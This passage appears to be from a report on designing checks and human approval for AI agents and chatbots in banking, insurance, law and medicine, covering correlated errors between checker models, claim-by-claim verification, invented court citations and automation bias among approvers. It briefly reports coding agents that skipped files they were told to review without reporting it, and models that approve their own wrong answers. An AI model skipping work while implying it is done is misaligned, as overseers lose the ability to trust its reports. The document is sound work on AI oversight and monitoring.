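The main objection to second-model checks is that two models trained on similar text and given the same documents will tend to make the same errors, as with the smudged digit in the discussion of dual approval. If a checking model shares a fraction s of the agent's errors and misses a fraction m of the others, it misses a fraction s + (1 − s)m in total. With the clerks' error rates from that discussion (one payment in 100 wrong, and m = 10%), 5.5 payments in 1,000 would go out wrong if the models shared half their errors, compared with one in 1,000 if they shared none.

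Studies have found that AI models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

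Models are especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models questions about medical images and then had them check the answers. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, even though it was not shown which model had written it.

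All these figures come from questions with a known answer. There seem to be no published rates for payments, where many errors are simple misreadings that a checking model may well catch. Still, the figures mean that agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if a shared error is consistent with everything else the models say, comparing their answers won't reveal a contradiction.

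### Making the check more independent

The most obvious remedy is to use a different model, which helps somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain more from a checker in another family than from one in their own, and that the gain shrinks as the two models become more alike. Eminovic and colleagues chose their checker partly for this reason. A candidate from the same family as their test agent had approved only 12 of 20 correct pieces of work and missed a contradiction.

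However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even models from different companies share many errors, with more overlap among the more accurate ones, so the problem may grow as models improve. A different kind of model may not help either. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), decision models similar to Kev made many of the same errors as ordinary language models when grading work. In the radiology study, replacing Gemma with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the agents did not reduce high-severity errors. The change halved the number of blocks, but about the same share of them were unnecessary.

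Giving the checker different information probably helps more than using a different model. Zhang and colleagues used the same model as agent and checker, and it judged actions much better once it had a guideline. The misleading documents in the radiology study also suggest this, since even a capable checker has little reason to doubt a convincing letter if it sees nothing else. For the unfinished repair, the useful new information is the customer's email.

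Giving the checking model more documents helps only if it reads them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, usually without reporting it. In other tests it cites, agents noticed 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. It is therefore safer to send the checking model the three relevant emails than the entire claim file. Having the model quote the sentence behind each answer is also safer, because software can then confirm that the sentence exists.

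Narrower questions also make the check more independent. Jin and colleagues first hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again, but when the proposed answer was wrong, the model made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. They had more success when they reduced the disagreement between two answers to one visible detail. A fresh run of the model reported that detail without knowing either answer, and its report was used to choose between them. In a first test, this caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones.

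Fixed rules should still come first, because a model's errors can't affect a comparison that ordinary code makes. If the code has already matched the account number and the order, the checking model only has to answer questions about meaning. For the garage payment, the insurer might ask three such questions.

| Question | What the model sees | What the checkpoint does |
|---|---|---|
| What total does the invoice give, including VAT? | Only the invoice, without the proposed amount | Compares the answer with the proposal and returns a mismatch to the agent |
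| Does any message suggest that the repair is unfinished or faulty? | The customer's messages since the car went in | Sends the payment to the claims handler if the answer is yes |
| Is there work on the invoice that the reported damage doesn't explain? | The invoice and the handler's damage report | Sends the payment to the claims handler if the answer is yes |

The customer's email about the car door would stop the £1,200 payment at the second question. Without it, all three answers could be favourable and the garage would be paid for work it never did.

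## Checking written answers before they reach a client, court or patient

An AI system can do harm without taking any action if somebody relies on what it writes. Suppose a homeowner asks her bank's chatbot what it would cost to leave her mortgage early, because switching to a cheaper lender would save her £3,500. The chatbot gives the charge as £3,278, but it is actually £3,728. She switches, expecting to gain £222, but loses £228. Similarly, an AI-drafted hospital discharge letter might include an instruction to continue a blood thinner that the hospital had stopped, and the patient's doctor might prescribe it.

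In both cases, the only step a checkpoint could block is the sending of the text, so it has to check the content first.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings provide the best evidence of such errors, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the citations and courts publish what they find. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases in late November. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

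According to Charlotin, the database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In the lawyers' cases where courts ordered a payment, the median was $3,000.

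Some penalties are much heavier. On 24 November, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). When a federal court asked her for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. She was also suspended for neglecting other clients, so the citations alone might have brought a lighter penalty. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

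Searching for each case in an official database would have caught the four in Ohio, but other errors need a closer check. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered a London filing that cited five nonexistent cases. One carried the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates, so searching for the number alone would have returned a real case. The barrister denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

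Many errors now involve real cases. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single brief to a US appeals court. The brief attributed nearly all the quotations to real judgments. One misstatement was that a court had reversed a penalty it had actually upheld. The lawyer had to pay $2,500.

| Fault | Example | Check that would have caught it |
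|---|---|---|
| **The case does not exist** | Ohio | Search for it in an official database |
| **An invented case has a real reference number** | *Ayinde* | Compare the name and court as well as the number |
| **A real case, but an invented quotation** | *Fletcher* | Search the judgment for the quoted words |
| **A real case that does not support the point** | *Fletcher* | Read the relevant passage |

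A program with access to the full judgments can do the first three checks. The fourth requires understanding the text. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a search and a quick skim can both miss the error when a real case is cited for the wrong point.

Checkers have to compare the answer with the judgment itself, not an AI tool's summary of it. This is still necessary with specialist tools, since Vaquill AI found roughly 30 to 40 American entries that named a product sold to lawyers. Each new document also needs its own check. Legal Futures reports that two nonexistent authorities in a document from British prosecutors were carried into a second one, and that nobody identified them when the court decided whether to let the case proceed.

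The check also takes time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over AI-generated citations but spared a third, who said he had received the filing at the last minute. A firm could refuse to file anything unchecked, which would at least reveal the problem before the deadline.

Courts disagree about whether this needs new rules. The court in *Fletcher* considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing duties were enough. By contrast, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new American court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

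Scientific publishing has a similar problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them, although looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks to automate.

### The Air Canada ruling and what followed

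In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong advice from its chatbot. The chatbot had told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website and, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. The award was only about C$812, including interest and fees, and the decision does not bind other courts.

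Later law has mostly taken the same direction. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the answer caused the loss. In *Ayinde*, the High Court held that lawyers who rely on AI research must check it, just as they must check a trainee's work.

For a firm designing checks, the ruling means that a link to the correct policy may not excuse a wrong answer above it.

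### Checking an answer claim by claim

The checks on citations are part of a more general procedure:

1. **Split the answer into claims**, each of which can be true or false by itself. Conditions such as "if you repay early" must stay attached to their claims. A simple program can confirm that every number, date and name in the answer appears in at least one claim.
2. **Find the source for each claim.** The firm should decide in advance which source counts, such as the account record for a balance. A search for the most similar document might return last year's leaflet.
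3. **Test whether the source supports the claim.** A source that says nothing about the claim counts as a failure, just like one that contradicts it.
4. **Recompute every number** with ordinary code.
5. **Compare the answer with the firm's approved wording**, including anything the answer is required to mention.
6. **Withhold whatever fails, or pass it to a person.**

Suppose the chatbot's full answer to the homeowner is: "Your fixed rate of 4.35% ends on 31 March 2027. If you repay the whole mortgage before then, you will pay an early repayment charge of 2% of the balance. On today's balance of £186,400, the charge would be £3,278." These three sentences contain six claims.

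| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed rate is 4.35% | Mortgage offer | Supported |
| It ends on 31 March 2027 | Mortgage offer | Supported |
| Repaying the whole mortgage before that date triggers a charge | Conditions in the offer | Supported |
| The charge is 2% of the balance | Table of charges in the offer | Supported |
| The balance today is £186,400 | Account record | Supported |
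| The charge would be £3,278 | 2% × £186,400 | **Fails:** the result is £3,728 |

The bank needs both checks because only the arithmetic check catches this error. If the chatbot had instead taken a 3% charge from an old leaflet, it would have correctly calculated £5,592 from the wrong percentage, and only the comparison with the offer would have caught the mistake.

In this case, once the software has confirmed the balance and the percentage, it can put its own result into an approved sentence, so the bank doesn't need to rerun the model. Having the software do the calculation from the start would be safer still.

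The answer could also mislead by omission even if all six claims are correct. If the mortgage lets the homeowner repay 10% a year without a charge, she would probably want to know. A reviewer would catch this omission only by checking the answer against the list of required content. Similarly, a hospital could require its discharge letters to list any medicines it stopped.

Removing a failed citation is not enough if the claim it supported stays in the text. In an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, lawyers deleted fake cases but left the statements of law in place, and the court called this a cover-up. Deleting a whole sentence can also remove information the reader needs. Without its second and third sentences, the chatbot's answer would be accurate but would omit the charge. The checkpoint should therefore repeat the check for required content after any deletion.

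### How reliable the support test is

A model given the right documents may still use them incorrectly. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

A basic test of a citation is whether the cited page opens and contains the figure given in the answer. In an audit of the AI search engine Perplexity, 34.7% of 1,826 citations failed this test, according to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026). Some correct claims could fail because of formatting, such as when the page says "1.2 million" and the answer says "1,200,000". The test can also miss a bad citation if the page contains the right number in a sentence about something else.

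Checking an answer's meaning usually requires a model. There seem to be no published error rates for checking mortgage answers, but the 2026 study by Habib and colleagues used a model for a similar task, comparing rules with the written policy. The model missed five of the 31 wrong rules (16%) and needlessly flagged about 49 of the 683 right ones (7%), so about two in three of its flags were unnecessary, much as in the radiology experiment.

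False blocks add up when an answer contains several claims. If a model checked all six mortgage claims and wrongly rejected 7% of correct ones, with errors occurring independently, it would stop about 35% of entirely correct answers (1 − 0.93^6). Ordinary code can compare the rate, date, percentage and balance with the bank's records and recompute the charge. Only the early repayment condition then requires a model, so the share of correct answers stopped falls to 7%.

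### Setting a threshold for declining to answer

A support test often produces a score rather than a yes or no, so the bank has to choose the score below which the chatbot declines to answer. It can use a method called conformal prediction to set this threshold from past answers that staff have marked right or wrong.

Suppose the bank has 99 wrong answers and sorts them by score. It sets the threshold at the 95th lowest score and releases only new answers that score higher. If the next wrong answer is similar to the earlier ones, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions in the sorted list. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the bank has at most a 5% chance of releasing that answer.

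More generally, with n past wrong answers and an acceptable chance α of releasing a new wrong answer, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a 5% chance, the bank needs at least 19 wrong answers. With fewer, it would have to decline everything to get the guarantee.

The guarantee covers how many wrong answers are released. It doesn't cover the share of released answers that are wrong, which also depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The table assumes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

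| Share of right answers above the threshold | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 540 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 180 | 5 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 10% |

In the last row, the score is useless. The chatbot declines 95% of questions, and the answers it still gives are no more reliable than before. A model's own stated confidence could be almost as useless, since it separated good work from bad so poorly in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

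The guarantee also holds only on average across all questions. If one wrong answer in 20 concerns self-employed borrowers, the chatbot could release all of those and still meet the 5% limit. The bank could set a separate threshold for these borrowers, but it would need at least 19 past wrong answers about them. The bank also needs fresh data after it launches a product, changes its documents or updates the model, because new answers may no longer resemble the old ones.

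### How often models guess

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer on their own. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions on subjects including law, health and business. The original version had 6,000 questions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

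The lowest rates this autumn were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The firm's November figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or about 57% of those it did not get right.

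A low rate of wrong answers does not by itself make a model useful. A model that answered only 20% of questions correctly and answered 8% of the rest wrongly would give 64 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, about half as many as Claude Fable 5.2, but it would leave 736 questions without a proper answer.

These rates do not apply directly to the mortgage chatbot. The benchmark tests what a model learned in training, while the chatbot can read the offer and the account record. The chatbot might misread a table, use an outdated document or add a condition that is not in the offer, and the benchmark measures none of these errors. The rates also cover only questions the model failed to answer correctly, and supplying the documents changes which questions those are. A bank could use the benchmark to choose models to try, but it should then test them on its own questions, including some that the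 documents do not answer.

The term "hallucination rate" can mislead because different evaluations can produce figures that aren't comparable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. OpenAI used its own evaluation, so its figures can't be compared with those from Artificial Analysis.

### Approval before use under FINRA Rule 2210

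American brokers have long needed a person's approval for some of what they write to customers. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), from the industry regulator FINRA, explains how this works under FINRA's Rule 2210. A written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, must approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm can supervise more flexibly. Some retail communications are exempt from approval, including those that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

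The rule is easier to apply to a brochure than to a chatbot. FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Advertising Regulation* says that chatbot messages may fall into any of the rule's categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. Suppose a broker's chatbot recommends the same fund to 26 customers in a month, wording it slightly differently each time. If these count as 26 separate messages, they are correspondence, but if they count as one, a principal should have approved it before the first customer read it, when the broker couldn't yet know how many customers would ask.

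A cautious broker could have a principal approve a set of answers about its funds. The chatbot would only choose among these answers and fill in figures from the broker's records, and a person would handle questions the set doesn't cover. This would make the chatbot less flexible, but a principal would have approved every sentence that recommends something.

In July, FINRA proposed replacing the fixed approval requirement with written procedures. Each firm would decide, based on risk, which retail communications need approval before use, considering factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message makes a recommendation. Firms would remain fully responsible for what they send, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The comment period closed on 11 September, and the existing rule applies unless the SEC approves a change.

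In *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta argues that reviewing a message is a reasonable control when a person drafts it but "theater" when a model drafts ten thousand. He would ask firms to show that they control the system that produces the messages. That is a good argument for claim-by-claim checks, which can run on every message, though a principal would still need to approve the standard wording they use.

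Qualified people who approve communications also miss many faults. Firms must have a principal approve a communication before they file it with FINRA, whose staff then review it. Between 2023 and 2025, the staff found faults in 10% of the 172,898 retail communications that firms filed after first use, and in 24% of the 4,501 that firms filed before first use.

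## Designing human approval that catches errors

Approvers at banks and insurers also miss faults, sometimes enormous ones. In each of the three cases below, people had to accept or refuse a finished proposal on a screen, as an AI agent's approver does, though no AI agent was involved.

### Citigroup's Revlon payment, August 2020

Citibank administered a loan that a group of lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, repaying a loan that was not due until 2023. The fullest account is federal judge Jesse Furman's trial decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

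Some of the lenders were leaving the loan that day. To handle this in the bank's loan software, staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying everything, then tried to redirect the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank. This required changing three fields on the screen, but staff changed only one.

Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, a process it called six-eye approval. One contractor in India entered the transaction, another checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that the one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

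Staff found the mistake the next morning. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate, but a group of hedge funds that had received more than $500 million refused. Furman ruled that they could keep the money, and an appeals court did not overturn his decision until September 2022.

Furman wrote that the approval process "obviously failed in this instance" but that the unprecedented nature of the mistake suggested it had generally worked, Financial Advisor reports. That inference is weak. Large mistakes may have been rare because the people entering payments were careful, so the rarity alone doesn't show how many errors the second and third person caught.

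The three people at Citibank who approved the payment shared a false belief about the software, so a fourth person with the same belief would have approved it too. They checked the settings but needed to see how much money would leave the bank. A screen that showed "leaving the bank: $900 million" next to "interest due: $7.8 million" would probably have stopped any of them, and a fixed rule could have compared the two figures automatically.

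### The $81 trillion credit, April 2024

Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it, according to Fortune (2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

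The Financial Times reported that staff had used a rarely needed back-up screen. Its amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete.

Citigroup called this an inputting error and said a payment that large would not have gone through anyway, according to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*. That is plausible, since no bank has $81 trillion to send. But smaller errors are harder to dismiss this way, and Lang (2025) reports in *Bank error in your favor* that the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year.

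The second official probably approved the credit without reading the amount, and may have checked only the customer's name and account, or very little at all. The employee who caught the error was looking at the bank's balances, where its effect was obvious. The bank could also have caught it without a person, by using a rule that refuses any credit above a few billion dollars. Such a rule costs almost nothing and avoids the mistakes that reviewers make when they are tired.

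### Cigna's bulk denials

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system at the American health insurer Cigna that checked the procedure on each claim against a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for. If the two did not match, the system added the claim to a batch for a company doctor to sign. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

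Cigna disputes that description. It says the system is simple sorting software, not AI, and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also says the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't keep anyone from getting care. A patient whose claim Cigna denies may still have to pay the bill.

Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At two minutes each, it would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. The speed was therefore due more to the process than to any careless doctor. Before launching an approval step, a firm can divide its reviewers' available time by the expected number of cases. If the result is only a second or two per case, the reviewers won't be able to check the cases properly.

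Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach of the law, not whether the doctors had failed to review insurance claims properly.

The FSB's June draft gives approving a health insurance claim as its example of a decision that a person might sign off every time, because accuracy matters more than speed. Cigna's process nominally fitted that description, since a doctor signed off every denial.

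### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments can measure what these incidents only suggest, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and access to advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The training evidently did not protect them, but without an untrained group, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little.

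An earlier experiment on reading mammograms found a much bigger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify scans while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
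|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. If an insurer gives the approval queue to its newest staff, they will probably catch fewer errors than experienced staff would.

The study in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is closer to the work of approving an agent's actions. In it, 248 participants supervised an AI agent through six everyday tasks of varying risk. Some could edit the agent's plan, and some could step in while it carried the plan out. Participants helped when they corrected the agent as it worked, but they placed too much trust in plans that only looked plausible.

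There seem to be no published detection rates for people who approve payments that an AI agent has prepared. The medical figures show how low such rates can go, but they aren't an estimate for a payments department, where the approver can often look up the right answer.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

The best data on how people respond to agents' requests come from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it edits files or runs many kinds of commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

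Many users stop answering approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That suits programmers, who can usually restore earlier code, but not someone releasing instant payments, which are hard to reverse.

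A 93% approval rate could come from careful reviewers as easily as from careless ones. If ten requests in 1,000 are harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes approves 99% of all requests. The approval rate doesn't measure whether reviewers refused the right ones.

Hospitals ran into the same problem decades ago, when prescribing software began to warn doctors about allergies and drug interactions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. In a 2014 study of alerts to outpatient doctors, Nanji and colleagues found that the doctors had overridden about half, and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. People who learn to dismiss useless warnings also dismiss useful ones, as Citigroup's trader did in 2022 with an alert box containing 711 warnings.

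### What the approver sees

There is good evidence for showing approvers the effect of an action. The best comes from the Revlon payment and the $81 trillion credit, because in both cases somebody caught the error once its effect was visible. There is less evidence for any particular layout. The table compares two screens for a £6,000 payment to one of the insurer's garages.

| | A screen that invites a click | A screen that helps |
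|---|---|---|
| **Effect and amount** | "Process proposal 20817?" | £6,000.00 will leave the claims account tomorrow for the account ending 4471 |
| **Source** | The agent's summary of the invoice | The invoice, the damage report and the customer's latest messages |
| **What is unusual** | "Agent confidence: 96%" | Bank details changed 12 days ago; the largest earlier payment was £2,900 |
| **Refusing** | Write an explanation and correct the proposal | One click and a reason from a short list |

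As with the fixed rules, the facts on the screen should come from the insurer's own records and not from the agent.

Adding the agent's reasons for the payment can make approval worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Showing the approver which line of the invoice gives the total is safer than explaining why the payment is in order, because the approver can check that line in a few seconds.

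The approver also needs information that the agent doesn't have. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both where people alone did better than the AI system, but it tended to do worse than the AI system alone where the AI system was better. Asking a clerk to recheck arithmetic that the checkpoint has already done is therefore a poor use of her time. A claims handler who spoke to the customer yesterday, however, can use that conversation to judge whether the garage finished the repair.

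### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy for automation bias is to have the approver form her own view before seeing the agent's. For example, she might read the invoice and type in the total before the screen shows the agent's proposed amount. If the two amounts differ, the checkpoint holds the payment.

There is moderately good evidence that having reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion reduces unthinking acceptance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making 199 participants think before accepting an AI system's suggestions. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants liked them least, so a firm should expect complaints.

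*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) reports a drawback of having reviewers record a provisional opinion before they see the AI system's. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who did this were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

This matters less for a payment than for a diagnosis, because if two totals disagree, software can send both to a second person to settle. For a judgement such as whether a customer is vulnerable, the firm may be replacing one bias with another. The method makes sense for a few high-value actions with a definite answer, not for every item in the queue.

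### Time and workload

People usually respond less well to approval requests when they receive more of them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received reminders from their record software. For each additional reminder in a patient's visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, but its findings are consistent with the rest of the research on alerts. A limit on the number of requests probably has the strongest support of the design choices here.

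A firm can see the effect by calculating the figures for its own queue. Suppose the insurer's triggers send 120 payments a day to one approver, who has six hours to review them, or three minutes each. Forty are first payments to new suppliers, and 3% of those are wrong. Of the other 80, 0.5% are wrong. In a five-day week, the approver receives about eight wrong payments.

If hurried reviews catch 40% of errors, the approver stops about three of the eight. If she reviews only the 40 first payments, a third of the total, for nine minutes each and catches 80% of their errors, she stops about five. These catch rates are assumptions, and a firm would have to measure its own, but the selective review still stops more errors as long as hurrying makes reviewers miss many more errors and the errors are concentrated in payments the firm can identify.

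A daily limit on how many payments each person can approve is better than disabling the approve button for 30 seconds, which some firms may prefer. An approver can spend those 30 seconds reading email. The limit works only if payments beyond it wait or go to another approver, because otherwise they go through unchecked on busy days.

### Being able to refuse

Under the FSB draft's definition, meaningful oversight requires people with "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Firms tend to grant the authority formally but neglect the incentive.

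If refusing takes more work than approving, people will approve more. In the experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct every suggestion they marked as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag the error. For the garage payment, the approver should be able to refuse the proposal without repairing it, and the payment can go back to the agent or the claims handler.

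Managers create the same problem when they count how many payments an approver clears. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions instead. It also suggests making staff who did not design or develop a deployed system responsible for monitoring it, because they have less reason to defend it. Both ideas are sensible, though neither seems to have been tested in a bank.

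Approvers can also lose the skill needed to spot errors. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists workforce deskilling among the risks in the FSB's final report, and there is some evidence of it in medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Still, a clerk who has not prepared a payment for two years may no longer recognise an unusual one. Having approvers prepare some payments by hand each month could help prevent this and would take little time.

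### Two independent approvers

Firms often add a second approver for their riskiest actions, but the second often isn't independent of the first. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give medicines in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses independently, but they did so for only 36. For over 90% of the doses, the first nurse told the second what to expect, for instance by reading out the dose she had calculated. These shared checks were not associated with fewer errors than a check by one nurse.

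The case for a second approver, as firms usually arrange it, is therefore weak. A truly separate check is better supported, though more by reasoning and incidents than by trials. The checkpoint can keep two approvers independent by hiding the first one's decision from the second and showing them different material. If an insurer receives a letter requesting a change to a garage's bank details, one approver could examine the letter while the other phones the garage on a number the insurer already had. A forged letter might deceive the first approver, but it would not affect the phone call.

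The approvers at Citibank saw the same screen and had the same misunderstanding. If one of them had been responsible only for checking the total about to leave the bank, he would not have needed to know how the software worked.

### Planted errors and approvers who never refuse

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified form of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

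A better agent makes the approver's task harder. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one.

Airports project pictures of weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they missed one. A firm can do the same with false proposals, such as a payment whose account number doesn't match the letter on file. Laboratory evidence supports this fairly well. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. There seem to be no published trials with people who approve payments.

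The planted payment must never run. The checkpoint should mark it in a field that the approver cannot see, and the executor should reject every payment with that mark. The firm should test this rejection before it plants any errors. It should also tell staff that it plants them, or the first person who misses one will reasonably feel tricked.

A firm that doesn't plant errors to test its approvers has to judge them from its ordinary records. The FSB suggests investigating approvers who always accept an agent's recommendations, and also those who override so many that the agent itself may be at fault. How long a run of approvals must be to look suspicious depends on the error rate. If 0.5% of payments are wrong and an approver catches 80% of the errors, she will refuse about one payment in 250. At 40 reviews a day, she has a 45% chance of refusing nothing in a week but only about a 4% chance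 of refusing nothing in a month, so a month without a refusal is reason to talk to her.

Approvers' satisfaction with AI output can't replace such figures. At the bank in the FSB's draft that uses AI to prepare small-business loan proposals, credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. The content may well be valuable, but the rating doesn't measure how many wrong numbers they noticed.

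### The dispute over human review

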